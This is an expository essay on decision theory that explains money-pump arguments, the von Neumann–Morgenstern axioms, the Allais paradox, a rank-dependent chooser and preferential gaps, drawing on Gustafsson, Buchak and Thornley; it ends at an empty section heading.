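# Money Pumps and Other Ways to Show That Preferences Are Incoherent

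## What it means for preferences to be incoherent

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind choices. Its normative branch takes an agent's goals as given and asks which preferences a rational agent can hold together, where an agent is anything able to deliberate and act. Preferences are incoherent when they conflict with one another badly enough to be irrational, regardless of what the agent likes. Preferring tea to coffee is a matter of taste, but many arguments try to show that it is irrational to prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea.

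The most famous of these arguments is the money pump, a known set of offers under which an agent's preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces the first example to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey. Other arguments use bets that lose money whatever happens, options that turn out worse in every circumstance, or plans that an agent makes and then abandons. Most of these arguments are used to defend expected utility theory, the view that a rational agent ranks its options by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes.

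### Preferences, prospects and acts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from a single relation, finding one option at least as preferable as another. An agent prefers X to Y when it finds X at least as preferable as Y but not the reverse. It is indifferent when it finds each at least as preferable as the other. When it finds neither at least as preferable as the other, it has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap. Indifference and gaps look alike from outside, since the agent prefers neither option in both cases, but a slight improvement to one option can distinguish them. If I am indifferent between an apple and an orange, I should prefer the apple plus a penny to the orange, whereas if I can't compare the two fruits, I may still have no preference after the penny is added.

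An agent usually compares options whose outcomes are uncertain. A final outcome is a description of how the world turns out that covers everything the agent cares about, and a prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, such as an even chance of $10 or nothing. Some theories use acts instead of prospects. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) treats an act as a function from states to outcomes, where a state settles everything the agent is uncertain about except its own choices. Betting on heads and betting on tails are different acts because they pay in different states, but they yield the same prospect if the coin is fair and the prizes are equal.

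### Expected utility and the four axioms

A utility function u assigns a number to each final outcome. If prospect X gives the outcomes o₁, …, oₙ the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its expected utility is

EU(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

According to expected utility theory, an agent finds X at least as preferable as Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as great as Y's.

The utilities here summarise the agent's preferences, including its preferences between lotteries. They are not sums of money, and the agent need not have them in mind when it chooses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4.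 Amsterdam and Cardiff could have any other utilities, as long as Cardiff's is higher, but Bangkok's must still be three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

Being risk-averse about money does not by itself violate expected utility theory. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers someone who would take a sure £100 over a 20% chance of £1,000, even though the gamble pays £200 on average. This choice fits the theory if the person's utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for £100 and 4 for £1,000, because the gamble then has an expected utility of 0.8, which is less than the utility of 1 from the sure £100.

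John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved that some utility function fits an agent's preferences over prospects exactly when those preferences meet four axioms. Preferences that violate any of the axioms therefore fit no utility function. The examples of violations below are Gustafsson's.

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who can't compare an apple with an orange, and so neither prefers one nor is indifferent, violates it.
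- Transitivity: an agent that finds X at least as preferable as Y, and Y at least as preferable as Z, finds X at least as preferable as Z. A coffee drinker violates it who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and is indifferent in both cases, but who prefers three lumps to one.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y still prefers X after mixing each with the same chance of some Z. Someone violates it who prefers a sure $1 million to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, but a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million.
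- Continuity: an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of them. Someone violates it who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but who would accept no chance of death, however small, for the second bar.

In the independence example, the later pair comes from the earlier one by mixing in a 1/3 chance of nothing. The rationale for the axiom is that if the common part of the mixture comes about, it makes no difference which option the agent took, and if it doesn't, the agent is back to comparing X with Y. The rest of the theory relies heavily on this axiom, but Ozbek (2023), in *Expected utility, independence, and continuity*, notes that it was only implicit in von Neumann and Morgenstern's result and that the first explicit statements date from 1950 to 1952.

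Completeness is the axiom that philosophers most readily give up as a requirement of rationality. It requires a rational person to be able to rank, for example, two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, because anyone who has to choose will choose something. But most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many of them don't think people are obliged to have a judgement about every pair. A common fallback, due to Richard Jeffrey, requires only that the agent could fill the gaps in their preferences without violating the other axioms.

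### The Allais choices

Independence has its own famous problem case, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. It consists of two choices. In the version that Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, discuss, the agent first compares:

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: a 0.10 chance of $5 million, a 0.89 chance of $1 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing

It then compares:

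- C: a 0.11 chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 0.10 chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

Most people prefer A to B, and many of them also prefer D to C. With A, they avoid any risk of getting nothing. With either C or D, they will probably get nothing anyway, so D's extra 0.01 chance of that seems worth accepting for a chance at the larger prize.

No utility function fits both answers. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If the agent maximises expected utility and prefers A to B, then

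u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁ + 0.01u₀.

Taking 0.89u₁ from both sides leaves

0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

If it also prefers D to C, then

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀,

and taking 0.89u₀ from both sides leaves

0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

This is the reverse of the earlier inequality, so no values of u₀, u₁ and u₅ can satisfy both. The falling value of extra money explained the £1,000 lottery, but it can't explain these preferences, however steeply that value falls.

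Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, uses a table to show how the conflict with independence arises. The options are acts whose outcomes depend on a random whole number from 1 to 100.

| Option | Number is 1 | Number is 2–11 | Number is 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
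| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Without the last column, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. That column has the same entry for A as for B, and the same entry for C as for D, so by independence it shouldn't affect either choice. But it does affect the choices of people who give the usual answers.

### Failing an axiom, fitting no utility function, being irrational

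Calling these answers incoherent could mean that they violate an axiom, that no utility function represents them as maximising expected utility, or that they are irrational. The evidence for each claim is different, so it helps to distinguish them.

Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, preferences lack an expected utility representation if and only if they violate at least one of the four axioms, so satisfying independence alone is not enough to guarantee one. Ozbek describes an agent that ranks prospects by one expected utility function and uses another only to break ties. Someone who puts safety ahead of everything and considers money only when two options are equally safe might choose this way. These preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but fail continuity. No formula, whether expected utility or any other, can reproduce them by assigning a single number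 to each prospect. Other agents lack an expected utility representation but still maximise something definite, as the rank-dependent chooser below does.

Showing that preferences are incoherent doesn't yet show that they are irrational. The theorem establishes that agents who meet the axioms have a certain representation, but it has no premise about rationality. It therefore can't prove that rational agents must maximise expected utility, as it is supposed to in the deliberately blunt version of the usual argument that the forum post *On The Independence Axiom* gives. That conclusion also requires an argument that rational agents meet the axioms. Experimenters have collected many facts about what people choose, but these don't settle the question either. As Ahmed observes, a mismatch between the theory and actual practice may not matter normatively.

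A review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews distinguishes three replies to Allais. Buchak's own is to reject expected utility theory. She agrees that the usual answers don't fit the theory but denies that this makes them irrational. Gustafsson instead holds that anyone with these preferences is irrational. The third reply is to redescribe the outcomes so that the answers don't violate any axiom.

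Redescribing a single outcome is enough to remove the contradiction between preferring A to B and preferring D to C. Someone who picks B and draws the number 1 gets nothing after turning down a certain $1 million, which may be much worse to live with than getting nothing from D, so it can count as a separate outcome. If nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, then B has a lower expected utility than A as long as the new outcome's utility is below −9. At −10, for instance, B's expected utility is 0.99 and A's is 1, while D still beats C by 0.20 to 0.11. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the extra badness need not be a feeling of regret. A dying parent whose children will collect the money won't be around to regret anything, but may still dislike having run an avoidable risk.

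Letting outcomes include any feature at all weakens the theory, because any behaviour then maximises expected utility for an agent that has a basic desire to behave that way. It also causes a problem for measuring utility by lotteries. Suppose a mother has one treat and two children, and cares about fairness, so that one of her outcomes is "Abbie gets the treat, and not by chance". No lottery can have this outcome as a prize, because the prize would come about by chance. The textbook accepts these problems. Gustafsson tries to avoid them by treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. I think this identifies the right point of disagreement, though it doesn't settle it. The question becomes whether a rational agent may care about the missed certainty for its own sake, and people who find the Allais answers sensible will tend to think that it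 may.

### The rank-dependent chooser

Arguments about incoherence are easier to judge when applied to a specific agent. One such agent, the rank-dependent chooser, follows a simple case of Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which belongs to a family of rank-dependent theories that economists began developing in the 1980s.

The idea is to look at a prospect as a series of steps up from its worst outcome. Order the outcomes from worst to best, and let Pᵢ be the probability of doing at least as well as oᵢ. The chooser's value for the prospect is

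V(X) = u(o₁) + r(P₂)[u(o₂) − u(o₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(oₙ) − u(oₙ₋₁)].

Each bracket is the height of a step, and r determines how much weight the step gets. If r(p) = p, the formula is equivalent to expected utility. The rank-dependent chooser has r(p) = p², so a benefit with a probability of one half gets a weight of one quarter. The chooser's utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. Both steps therefore have height 1, and the formula simplifies to V = a² + b², where a is the chance of getting at least $1 million and b is the chance of getting $5 million.

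| Option | a | b | Expected utility (a + b) | Chooser's value (a² + b²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The chooser prefers A to B and D to C, as many people do. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would take B and D. Choosing B over A, or D over C, adds a 0.10 chance of the top step, which is worth 0.01 to the chooser, but lowers the chance of getting at least $1 million by one percentage point. Because the chooser squares probabilities, that percentage point matters more near certainty. Going from 1 to 0.99 reduces the value to the chooser by 0.0199, which is more than the 0.01 gained, while going from 0.11 to 0.10 reduces it by only 0.0021.

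The chooser's preferences are complete and transitive because it assigns one number, V, to every prospect over these three outcomes and prefers prospects with higher numbers. Its preferences are also continuous. Suppose it prefers X to Y and Y to Z. As the probability of X in a mixture of X and Z falls from 1 to 0, the chances a and b change smoothly, so V moves without jumps from the value of X to the value of Z. The chooser therefore prefers the mixture to Y when the probability of X is close enough to 1, and prefers Y to the mixture when it is close enough to 0.

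The chooser's preferences violate independence. It values a sure $1 million at 1 and a 10/11 chance of $5 million at 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, so it prefers the gamble. Mixing each option with a 0.89 chance of $1 million turns the sure million into A and the gamble into B, and the chooser now prefers A. Mixing in a 0.89 chance of nothing instead turns them into C and D, and the chooser still prefers the gamble, D.

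This agent is strongly averse to risk. Thoma and Weisberg calculate that an agent with this weighting, and utility proportional to dollars, would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. The values it assigns also depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. When Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a bell curve of ways that life might go after winning it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in utility, the agent prefers B to A, by 0.900 to 0.887, and the Allais pattern disappears. This is a serious difficulty for Buchak's claim to explain ordinary people's answers, but it does not affect the worked example, where the three prizes are final outcomes by stipulation.

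The chooser thus violates an axiom and has no expected utility representation. This leaves open whether the chooser is irrational, and theoretical tests are applied to it in the following sections. Buchak argues that such agents have consistent values and reason consistently towards them.

### The parts of a demonstration

To show that preferences are incoherent, we need a pattern of preferences, a fault that the pattern leads to, and a principle that makes the fault count against the preferences. In a money pump against the tea drinker, the pattern is the cycle of preferences, and the fault is paying for a cup of tea that was already on the table.

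Many people lose money without being irrational. A trader who knows something the agent doesn't can exploit anyone, and an agent that doesn't care about money makes no mistake in giving it away. Gustafsson therefore assumes a principle of unexploitability, roughly that it is irrational to knowingly give up something one cares about for what one could have kept for free. This principle covers only conduct, so to draw a conclusion about preferences he adds a principle of preferential invulnerability. According to this second principle, if some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to violate a requirement of rationality, those preferences are irrational in every situation. Without it, the tea drinker could reply that no such trader is ever likely to turn up. Gustafsson answers that being rational shouldn't depend on the luck of never meeting one.

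An objector can dispute any of these points. They can deny that the agent has the pattern, perhaps by redescribing the outcomes. They can deny that the pattern produces the fault, for example because the agent foresees the later offers. Or they can accept the fault but blame it on something other than the preferences.

The Allais answers alone show only a pattern of choices. Someone who takes A and then D has not paid for anything twice or turned down an option that was better in every state. Calling the violation of independence itself the mistake assumes that rational preferences satisfy independence, which Buchak denies. To persuade her, an argument has to put the chooser in a situation where they do something she would also regard as a mistake.

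## Money pumps: paying for what could be kept free

The money pump began as a story about academic jobs. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, imagine a Mr. S. who has a choice of three:

- A: a full professorship at $5,000
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

Mr. S. prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the prestige outweighs a small difference in salary. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is enough to outweigh the difference in rank. Each comparison looks sensible by itself, yet together they form a cycle. A cynical department head notices this and offers to replace C with B for $25. Mr. S. pays, then pays another $25 to replace B with A. The department head then points out that Mr. S. prefers C to A, and offers to arrange that trade too.

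The story stops just before Mr. S. pays to return to C. Its authors had already given a different argument against his preferences, that whichever job he picks, he prefers another. Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show Mr. S. paying for something he could have kept. He traces the term "money pump" to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips, which is also one of his sources for the version that became standard.

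### The standard pump

In the standard version, an agent with Mr. S.'s preferences starts with A. A trader offers to swap A for C, then C for B, and then B for A⁻, which is A minus a small payment, say $20. The agent prefers A to B, presumably by some margin, so if the payment is small enough it also prefers A⁻ to B. An agent that treats each offer as the only choice it will ever make accepts all three and ends up with A⁻, even though it could have kept A by refusing the first offer.

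Comparing all the available plans before starting doesn't necessarily help. The agent has no favourite among A, A⁻, B and C, because it prefers some other option to each of them, so it needs a special rule for choosing from a cycle. Gustafsson considers a rule that excludes an option only if some other option beats both it and everything it beats. This rule excludes A⁻, because A beats both A⁻ and B, but it permits A, B and C. The agent may then plan to accept two trades and stop at B. Once it has B, however, it can no longer get A. The third offer is then a choice between only A⁻ and B, and the agent takes A⁻.

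Both agents lose money because they fail to predict their own later choices. To show a fault in the preferences rather than in the agent's foresight, the argument has to work on an agent that knows every offer in advance. Such an agent can use backward induction. It works out what it would do at the last offer, uses this prediction to decide what it would do at the offer before, and continues back to the start. In the standard pump, the reasoning is:

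1. At the third offer, the choice is between A⁻ and B. The agent would take A⁻.
2. At the second offer, accepting B therefore leads to A⁻, while refusing leaves the agent with C. It prefers C to A and so presumably to A⁻ as well, which means it would refuse.
3. At the first offer, accepting therefore leads to C, while refusing means keeping A. The agent prefers C to A, so it accepts.

The agent swaps A for C, refuses the second trade and leaves with a job it prefers to the one it had. It has paid nothing, so the standard pump doesn't work on an agent with foresight.

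### A pump that works on agents with foresight

Traders can get around this by changing the offers. In *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, Rabinowicz (2001) describes how backward induction lets an agent avoid the standard pump, but not a modified pump he introduced in 2000. In Gustafsson's presentation of the modified pump, the trader repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in total. If the agent accepts the first offer, it will accept the other two and end up with A⁻. If it refuses the first, it will accept the next two and end up with B. It prefers A⁻ to B, so it accepts the first offer and eventually pays.

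A weakness of this pump is that it works only if the agent expects to choose rationally even after making a mistake. Suppose the agent predicts that, if it accepted the first offer, it would then foolishly refuse all the others and be left with C. Refusing the first offer would still lead to B, which it prefers to C, so it refuses. The foolish choices it predicted would only come after it had irrationally accepted the first offer. To rule out this prediction, we would have to assume that a rational agent expects to be rational even in situations it could only reach by being irrational, which seems too demanding.

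The Upfront Money Pump, which Gustafsson developed with Rabinowicz, avoids the problem by putting the payment first. The agent starts with A and keeps A if it refuses every offer. Once it accepts an offer, it receives no more.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A⁻ | Second offer, leading to B | Accepts, preferring A⁻ to B |
| Second | B | Third offer, leading to C | Accepts, preferring B to C |
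| Third | C | Keeps A | Accepts, preferring C to A |

The agent reasons from the bottom row up. It would take C at the third offer, so the second offer is effectively a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The first offer is then effectively a choice between A⁻ and B, and it takes A⁻. Mr. S. would pay the department head $20 to stop making offers and let him keep his current professorship, which he could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

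Here the argument doesn't depend on what the agent would do after a mistake, meaning an irrational choice. Suppose the agent could reach the third offer without a mistake. It would still be rational there and would take C. Foreseeing this at the second offer, it should have taken B, so it can reach the third offer only by making a mistake. Now suppose it could reach the second offer without a mistake. It would take B there and, foreseeing this at the first offer, should have taken A⁻. Refusing the first offer is therefore a mistake, so a rational agent with these preferences has to pay.

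The same design works for a cycle of any length. The trader first offers the agent's own option back at a small price, then offers each of the other options in the cycle in turn. If adding a penny to each option would not change the agent's preferences, Gustafsson can extend the sequence until the agent pays more than $1,000,000 to keep A.

### What the argument assumes

The offers alone don't establish that cyclic preferences are irrational. Gustafsson's argument also needs these premises:

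- Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something that one could have kept by walking away from every offer.
- A margin of preference: if the agent prefers X to Y, it would still prefer X to Y after some small payment. Without this, the agent could escape by preferring never to pay. If even the smallest coin is too much, the trader can ask for a small chance of a payment instead.
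- Backward induction: the agent predicts its later choices and acts on the predictions, at least at those offers that it can reach without choosing irrationally.
- Decision-tree separability: what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there.

The pump must also be a possible situation, and the agent's preferences must stay the same throughout. An agent could escape the pump by changing its preferences partway through, but Gustafsson points out that this doesn't justify the preferences it gave up.

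Opponents attack separability more often than any other premise. Mr. S. could keep his professorship by resolving at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. But at the third offer, he would have to turn down a job he prefers to his current one, purely because of the plan. Whether that can be rational also affects the money pump for independence.

### Objections to the case against cycles

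Gustafsson again appeals to preferential invulnerability to answer the objection that no such trader exists. For the same reason, he is untroubled by evidence that people don't let traders pump them indefinitely. If they revise their preferences to stop the losses, they seem to have accepted the argument's conclusion. But this reply depends heavily on the invulnerability principle. Anyone who thinks rationality is about coping with the circumstances one can expect to face will reject the principle, and will conclude only that cyclic preferences would be a liability if the trader appeared.

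A related objection is that some cycles involve options that no trader could offer together. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. He also prefers mountaineering to staying at home when those are his only options, since staying would then be cowardly. This is not yet a cycle, because staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from staying at home instead of going to Rome. Suppose he also prefers mountaineering to the outcome of staying at home when Rome was the only alternative. He now has a cycle, but no one could offer him that last choice, because mountaineering would then be an alternative too. Gustafsson replies that the man can reasonably care about the cowardice but not about the list of alternatives, so the relevant outcome is "home, without being a coward". A trader could in principle offer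 this against mountaineering. Whether a trader could do so in practice is less clear, and the example shows that we can't take the possibility of the pump for granted.

The agent might also describe the outcomes of the pump itself more finely. It could prefer A⁻ to B in general, but prefer B to "A⁻ when I could have kept A". It would then refuse the first offer in the Upfront Money Pump. Davidson and colleagues defended transitivity in a similar way. They suggested that if someone's ranking of x changes over time, we can remove the apparent violation by treating x now and x later as different alternatives. As with the Allais choices, though, if we allowed every such redescription, the axiom would rule nothing out.

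Gustafsson therefore argues that it is irrational to care about being pumped for its own sake. If the agent refuses the first offer, it can no longer be pumped, so its dislike of being pumped gives it no reason to change its later choices. It would go on to take B. It knows this at the start, so it knows that it won't keep A and should regard A as already lost. Paying for A⁻ is then bad only because it costs money. This is consistent, but someone who finds it humiliating to pay for their own property might not be persuaded. As Gustafsson acknowledges, the argument now includes a claim about what it is rational to care about, which a purely formal decision theory would leave open.

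Other critics object that the agent can't be blamed for failing to keep A, because at the first offer it has no way of making its later self refuse the other two. Gustafsson, who cites Buchak among these critics, agrees that paying is the sensible choice for an agent with these preferences. But its cyclic preferences are the reason it can't keep A, and the argument is a criticism of those preferences, not of the choice to pay.

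Ahmed suggests that the agent can regulate itself by avoiding, where possible, any option that might lead to something it would have rejected in a direct choice among all the available plans. It would have rejected A⁻, so it refuses to pay. Gustafsson thinks his backward-induction argument already shows that this refusal is irrational, but he also constructs a pump that self-regulation doesn't block. The agent starts with a gamble that gives A, B or C with equal probability. It can pay a small amount to keep the gamble without being offered a swap afterwards. If it refuses, it will be offered the option it prefers to whatever it wins, at twice the price. It would get C in place of A, A in place of B, or B in place of C. It would accept in every case, so refusing also leads to equal chances of A, B and C, but at twice the price. Both courses are worse than keeping the gamble for free, but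 the agent can't avoid both, so it pays the smaller amount.

Some philosophers object that money pumps prove too much, because an endless series of offers could exploit even an expected utility maximiser. The trader offers a little more money each time, but an agent that never stops accepting must return all of it and pay a bit extra. Accepting looks right at every step. But if rationality required the agent to accept every offer, the agent would predict at the first one that accepting leads to a loss, and it would refuse. So rationality can't require accepting them all. This removes the objection, but it doesn't tell the agent when to stop, and Gustafsson only sketches an answer to that.

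### Preferential gaps

Completeness needs a different sort of pump because an agent with a preferential gap has no preference for a trader to exploit. Gustafsson notes that if gaps behaved just like indifference, replacing all of an expected utility maximiser's indifferences with gaps would make the agent no easier to exploit. He therefore stipulates that a gap survives at least some small worsening of one option, as it does for the person who can't compare an apple with an orange even if one of them comes with a penny or two more or less. He also assumes that if a gap survives some small worsening of one option, it survives some small worsening of the other.

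The philosopher Ruth Chang described a simple case in 1997. An agent has an apple and can keep it or go on to a second choice, between an orange and the apple minus a penny. The agent doesn't prefer the apple to the orange, so it may go on. It also doesn't prefer the orange to the apple minus a penny, so it may then choose the apple minus a penny, which means paying for an apple it could have kept for free.

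The agent may do this, but its preferences don't require it to. It could just as well take the orange, and then the trader would only have exchanged one fruit for another. Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with the trader at every step. In a non-forcing pump, going along is never irrational, but at some step the agent could rationally do something else. The Upfront Money Pump is forcing, and Chang's case, read in this way, is non-forcing.

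Gustafsson argues that a rational agent would not enter Chang's second choice. Giving up the apple and then taking it back minus a penny is an irrational sequence, and he assumes that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice if the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order. The irrational choice must be the first, because by the second the free apple is gone and, given separability, no longer matters. He also assumes that whether the first choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so giving up the apple is irrational even if the agent then takes the orange. A rational agent with gaps should therefore keep an option rather than go on to a choice where it might take a worse version of that option and can't get anything it prefers to that worse version.

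This precaution protects the agent in Chang's case but forces a loss in Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump. The agent again starts with the apple and can keep it by refusing every offer.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | Apple minus one penny | Second offer |
| Second | Apple minus two pennies | Third offer |
| Third | Orange | Fourth offer |
| Fourth | Orange minus one penny | Keeps the apple |

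Working backwards:

1. At the fourth offer, the agent has no preference between the apple and the orange minus a penny, so it might take either.
2. At the third offer, it can have the orange now. If it refuses, it might end up with the orange minus a penny, and the only other possibility is the apple, which it doesn't prefer. As a precaution, it takes the orange.
3. At the second offer, the choice is therefore between the apple minus two pennies and the orange. The agent has no preference, so it might take either.
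4. At the first offer, it can have the apple minus one penny. Refusing might lead to the apple minus two pennies, and otherwise leads to the orange, which it doesn't prefer. As a precaution, it pays the penny.

The agent has now paid for an apple that it could have kept for free, and given the precaution, it had no rational alternative.

### The policy of not going back for something worse

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a rule that lets agents with gaps avoid these losses: never choose an option you like less than one you have already turned down. In Chang's case, an agent that has given up the apple won't take the apple minus a penny, so it takes the orange. In the Precaution Money Pump, an agent that refuses the first offer has turned down the apple minus one penny, so it won't pay two pennies at the second offer. If it also refuses the orange, it won't then take the orange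 minus a penny. It ends up with the apple or the orange and pays nothing. An agent that foresees this has no reason to pay a penny as a precaution at the start.

The policy doesn't require the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it uses backward induction. Suppose the agent turned down the apple and now has to choose between X and Y. The policy could conflict with its preferences only if it ruled out X for being worse than the apple and left the agent with Y, which it likes less than X. By transitivity, Y would also be worse than the apple. An agent that uses backward induction wouldn't have turned down the apple for a choice between two worse options.

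The policy isn't quite enough by itself. It covers only options the agent has already turned down, and at the first offer there are none. If the agent is certain that it would take the orange later, it might accept the apple minus a penny now, since it has no preference between the orange and the apple minus a penny. But it doesn't have to pay, and it can avoid the loss by also refusing to pay for anything it could still get for free under the policy.

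Gustafsson discusses a similar approach, in which an agent sticks to an earlier plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He accepts that this would block the argument for completeness if rationality required it, but denies that rationality requires it. At the fourth offer, the agent chooses between the apple and the orange minus a penny. It originally had a reason not to plan on the orange minus a penny, because it could have the orange without losing a penny, but that is no longer possible. Since the agent has no preference between the two remaining options, it is hard to say what would be irrational about taking the orange minus a penny.

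The dispute is over separability. Gustafsson holds that options the agent turned down earlier can't affect what is rational now, while Thornley's policy makes the agent's choice depend on such options. A defender of gaps could make the weaker claim that departing from the policy wouldn't be irrational but that the agent knows it won't depart. This is compatible with separability, but it conflicts with the assumption that an irrational sequence always contains an irrational choice. An agent that justifiably expected to take the orange, and then took the apple minus a penny on a whim, would have made an irrational sequence of choices, though no single choice was irrational. Gustafsson objects that a requirement on whole sequences is useless if the agent never has to choose differently at any point to satisfy it.

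This objection seems weaker than his case against cycles. An agent that reliably follows Thornley's policy has little reason to refuse an orange because of a later choice that it knows it won't make. The policy also never requires it to take an option that it likes less than the alternative. A policy that only resolves gaps won't help the agent in the Upfront Money Pump, because to keep A, that agent would have to refuse C at the third offer even though it prefers C.

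Pumps thus seem to give less support to completeness than to the ban on cycles. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) showed more generally that an agent's behaviour can meet their formal definition of invulnerability to money pumps, and a further requirement they call maximal opportunism, while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. To derive a consistent ranking of options that also obeys the sure-thing principle, they had to combine maximal opportunism with two additional conditions. Anyone who argues from "this agent can't be pumped" to "this agent's preferences are consistent" must therefore also defend other premises, such as Gustafsson's separability.

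### What depends on completeness, and the case of continuity

The dispute over gaps affects the other axioms because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. His argument for independence also assumes transitivity, and his argument for continuity also assumes both transitivity and independence. If rational agents can have gaps, none of these arguments succeeds as it stands. Some weaker conclusions would survive, since the Upfront Money Pump doesn't assume completeness. Neither does his argument against preferring X to Y while preferring a mixture of Y and Z to a mixture of X and Z with the same chance of Z.

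Even assuming the other three axioms, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump for continuity. An agent might value one prize so highly that it would pay a fixed sum, say $1, for any chance of it, however small. A trader can then collect the dollar for a one in a billion chance of having to hand over the prize, or one in a trillion. Conversely, someone might pay $1 to remove any chance of sudden death, however small. The trader can then collect the dollar for removing a risk that would almost certainly not have killed them.

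In both cases the agent gets a slightly better chance for its dollar, so it is not paying for exactly what it could have kept for free. Gustafsson therefore needs the stronger principle that it is also irrational to pay a fixed amount for something arbitrarily likely to turn out the same as what one already had. He concedes that this may be less plausible than the original principle. He could not use an ordinary pump instead, because some preferences violate continuity and satisfy the other three axioms, yet no trader can exploit them for a sure loss. One example is to prefer whichever prospect has the lower chance of the worst outcome, and to consider better outcomes only to break ties.

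Someone who cares infinitely more about one thing than another could also defend the payment. Gustafsson replies that such a person should be willing to pay any finite amount for the tiniest improvement in the odds, which seems fanatical. But he admits that an infinite difference in preference may justify this. His argument for continuity is therefore compelling only if rational agents don't have such differences.

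### The rank-dependent chooser

None of these pumps works on the rank-dependent chooser. It ranks every prospect by a single number, V, so its preferences have no cycles or gaps, which the Upfront Money Pump and the Precaution Money Pump respectively require.

The chooser's preferences are also continuous, so it won't keep paying a fixed sum for ever smaller changes in the odds. If a sure $1 million has a value of 1, a 0.001 chance of $1 million has a value of only 0.001², or 0.000001. Replacing the sure $1 million with a 0.999 chance lowers the value by 1 − 0.999², or 0.001999. Both amounts shrink towards zero as the change in probability does, so if a payment lowers value by a fixed amount, the chooser will refuse to pay once the change is small enough. A trader can exploit the chooser's violation of independence only by placing chance events between the offers.

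## Cyclic preferences without a trader

The money pump argument against cyclic preferences requires a trader, a series of offers, and premises about how an agent handles its later choices. Other arguments require none of these. They concern a single choice or the preferences themselves, so an agent can't escape these arguments by looking ahead or sticking to a plan.

### No best option

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and can have any one of the three. Whichever it picks, it could have had something it prefers. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes used this argument against Mr. S. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve makes the same point about value judgments. If we judge three options better than one another in a cycle, we must choose one that we regard as worse than another. *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) describes the practical effect as paralysis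 whenever there are more than two options.

The argument relies on what Gustafsson calls the Maximization Rule, which permits an agent to choose an option exactly when it prefers no other available option to it. If the agent's preferences over the available options form a cycle, the rule permits none of them. But an agent with a preferential gap between two options prefers neither to the other, so it may take either.

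The rule has exceptions. If someone may name any whole number of dollars and receive that sum, every choice is worse than some other, yet there is nothing wrong with preferring more money to less. A defender of the argument can restrict the rule to finite sets of options. In a finite set, only a cycle can leave an agent with nothing it may choose, so the problem comes from the preferences rather than the range of options.

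The agent might instead adopt the more lenient rule discussed with the standard pump, which permits all three options in a cycle. The agent can then act, but its preference for C over A no longer rules out choosing A when C is available.

The lenient rule also makes whether A is permissible depend on whether B is available. If the only options are A and C, the agent must take C, but adding B makes A permissible. This violates alpha, the condition that an option permissible in a larger set stays permissible when other options are removed. Some theories of rationality do without alpha. According to *Rational choice*, for instance, an agent chooses rationally if any outcome it might reach through a series of decisions is one it would have chosen directly from all the outcomes the series could lead to. On this account, violating alpha is not in itself a fault. The no-best-option argument is therefore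 strongest for people who think that preferring C to A consists, at least partly, in being unwilling to take A when C is available.

### A conflict with dominance

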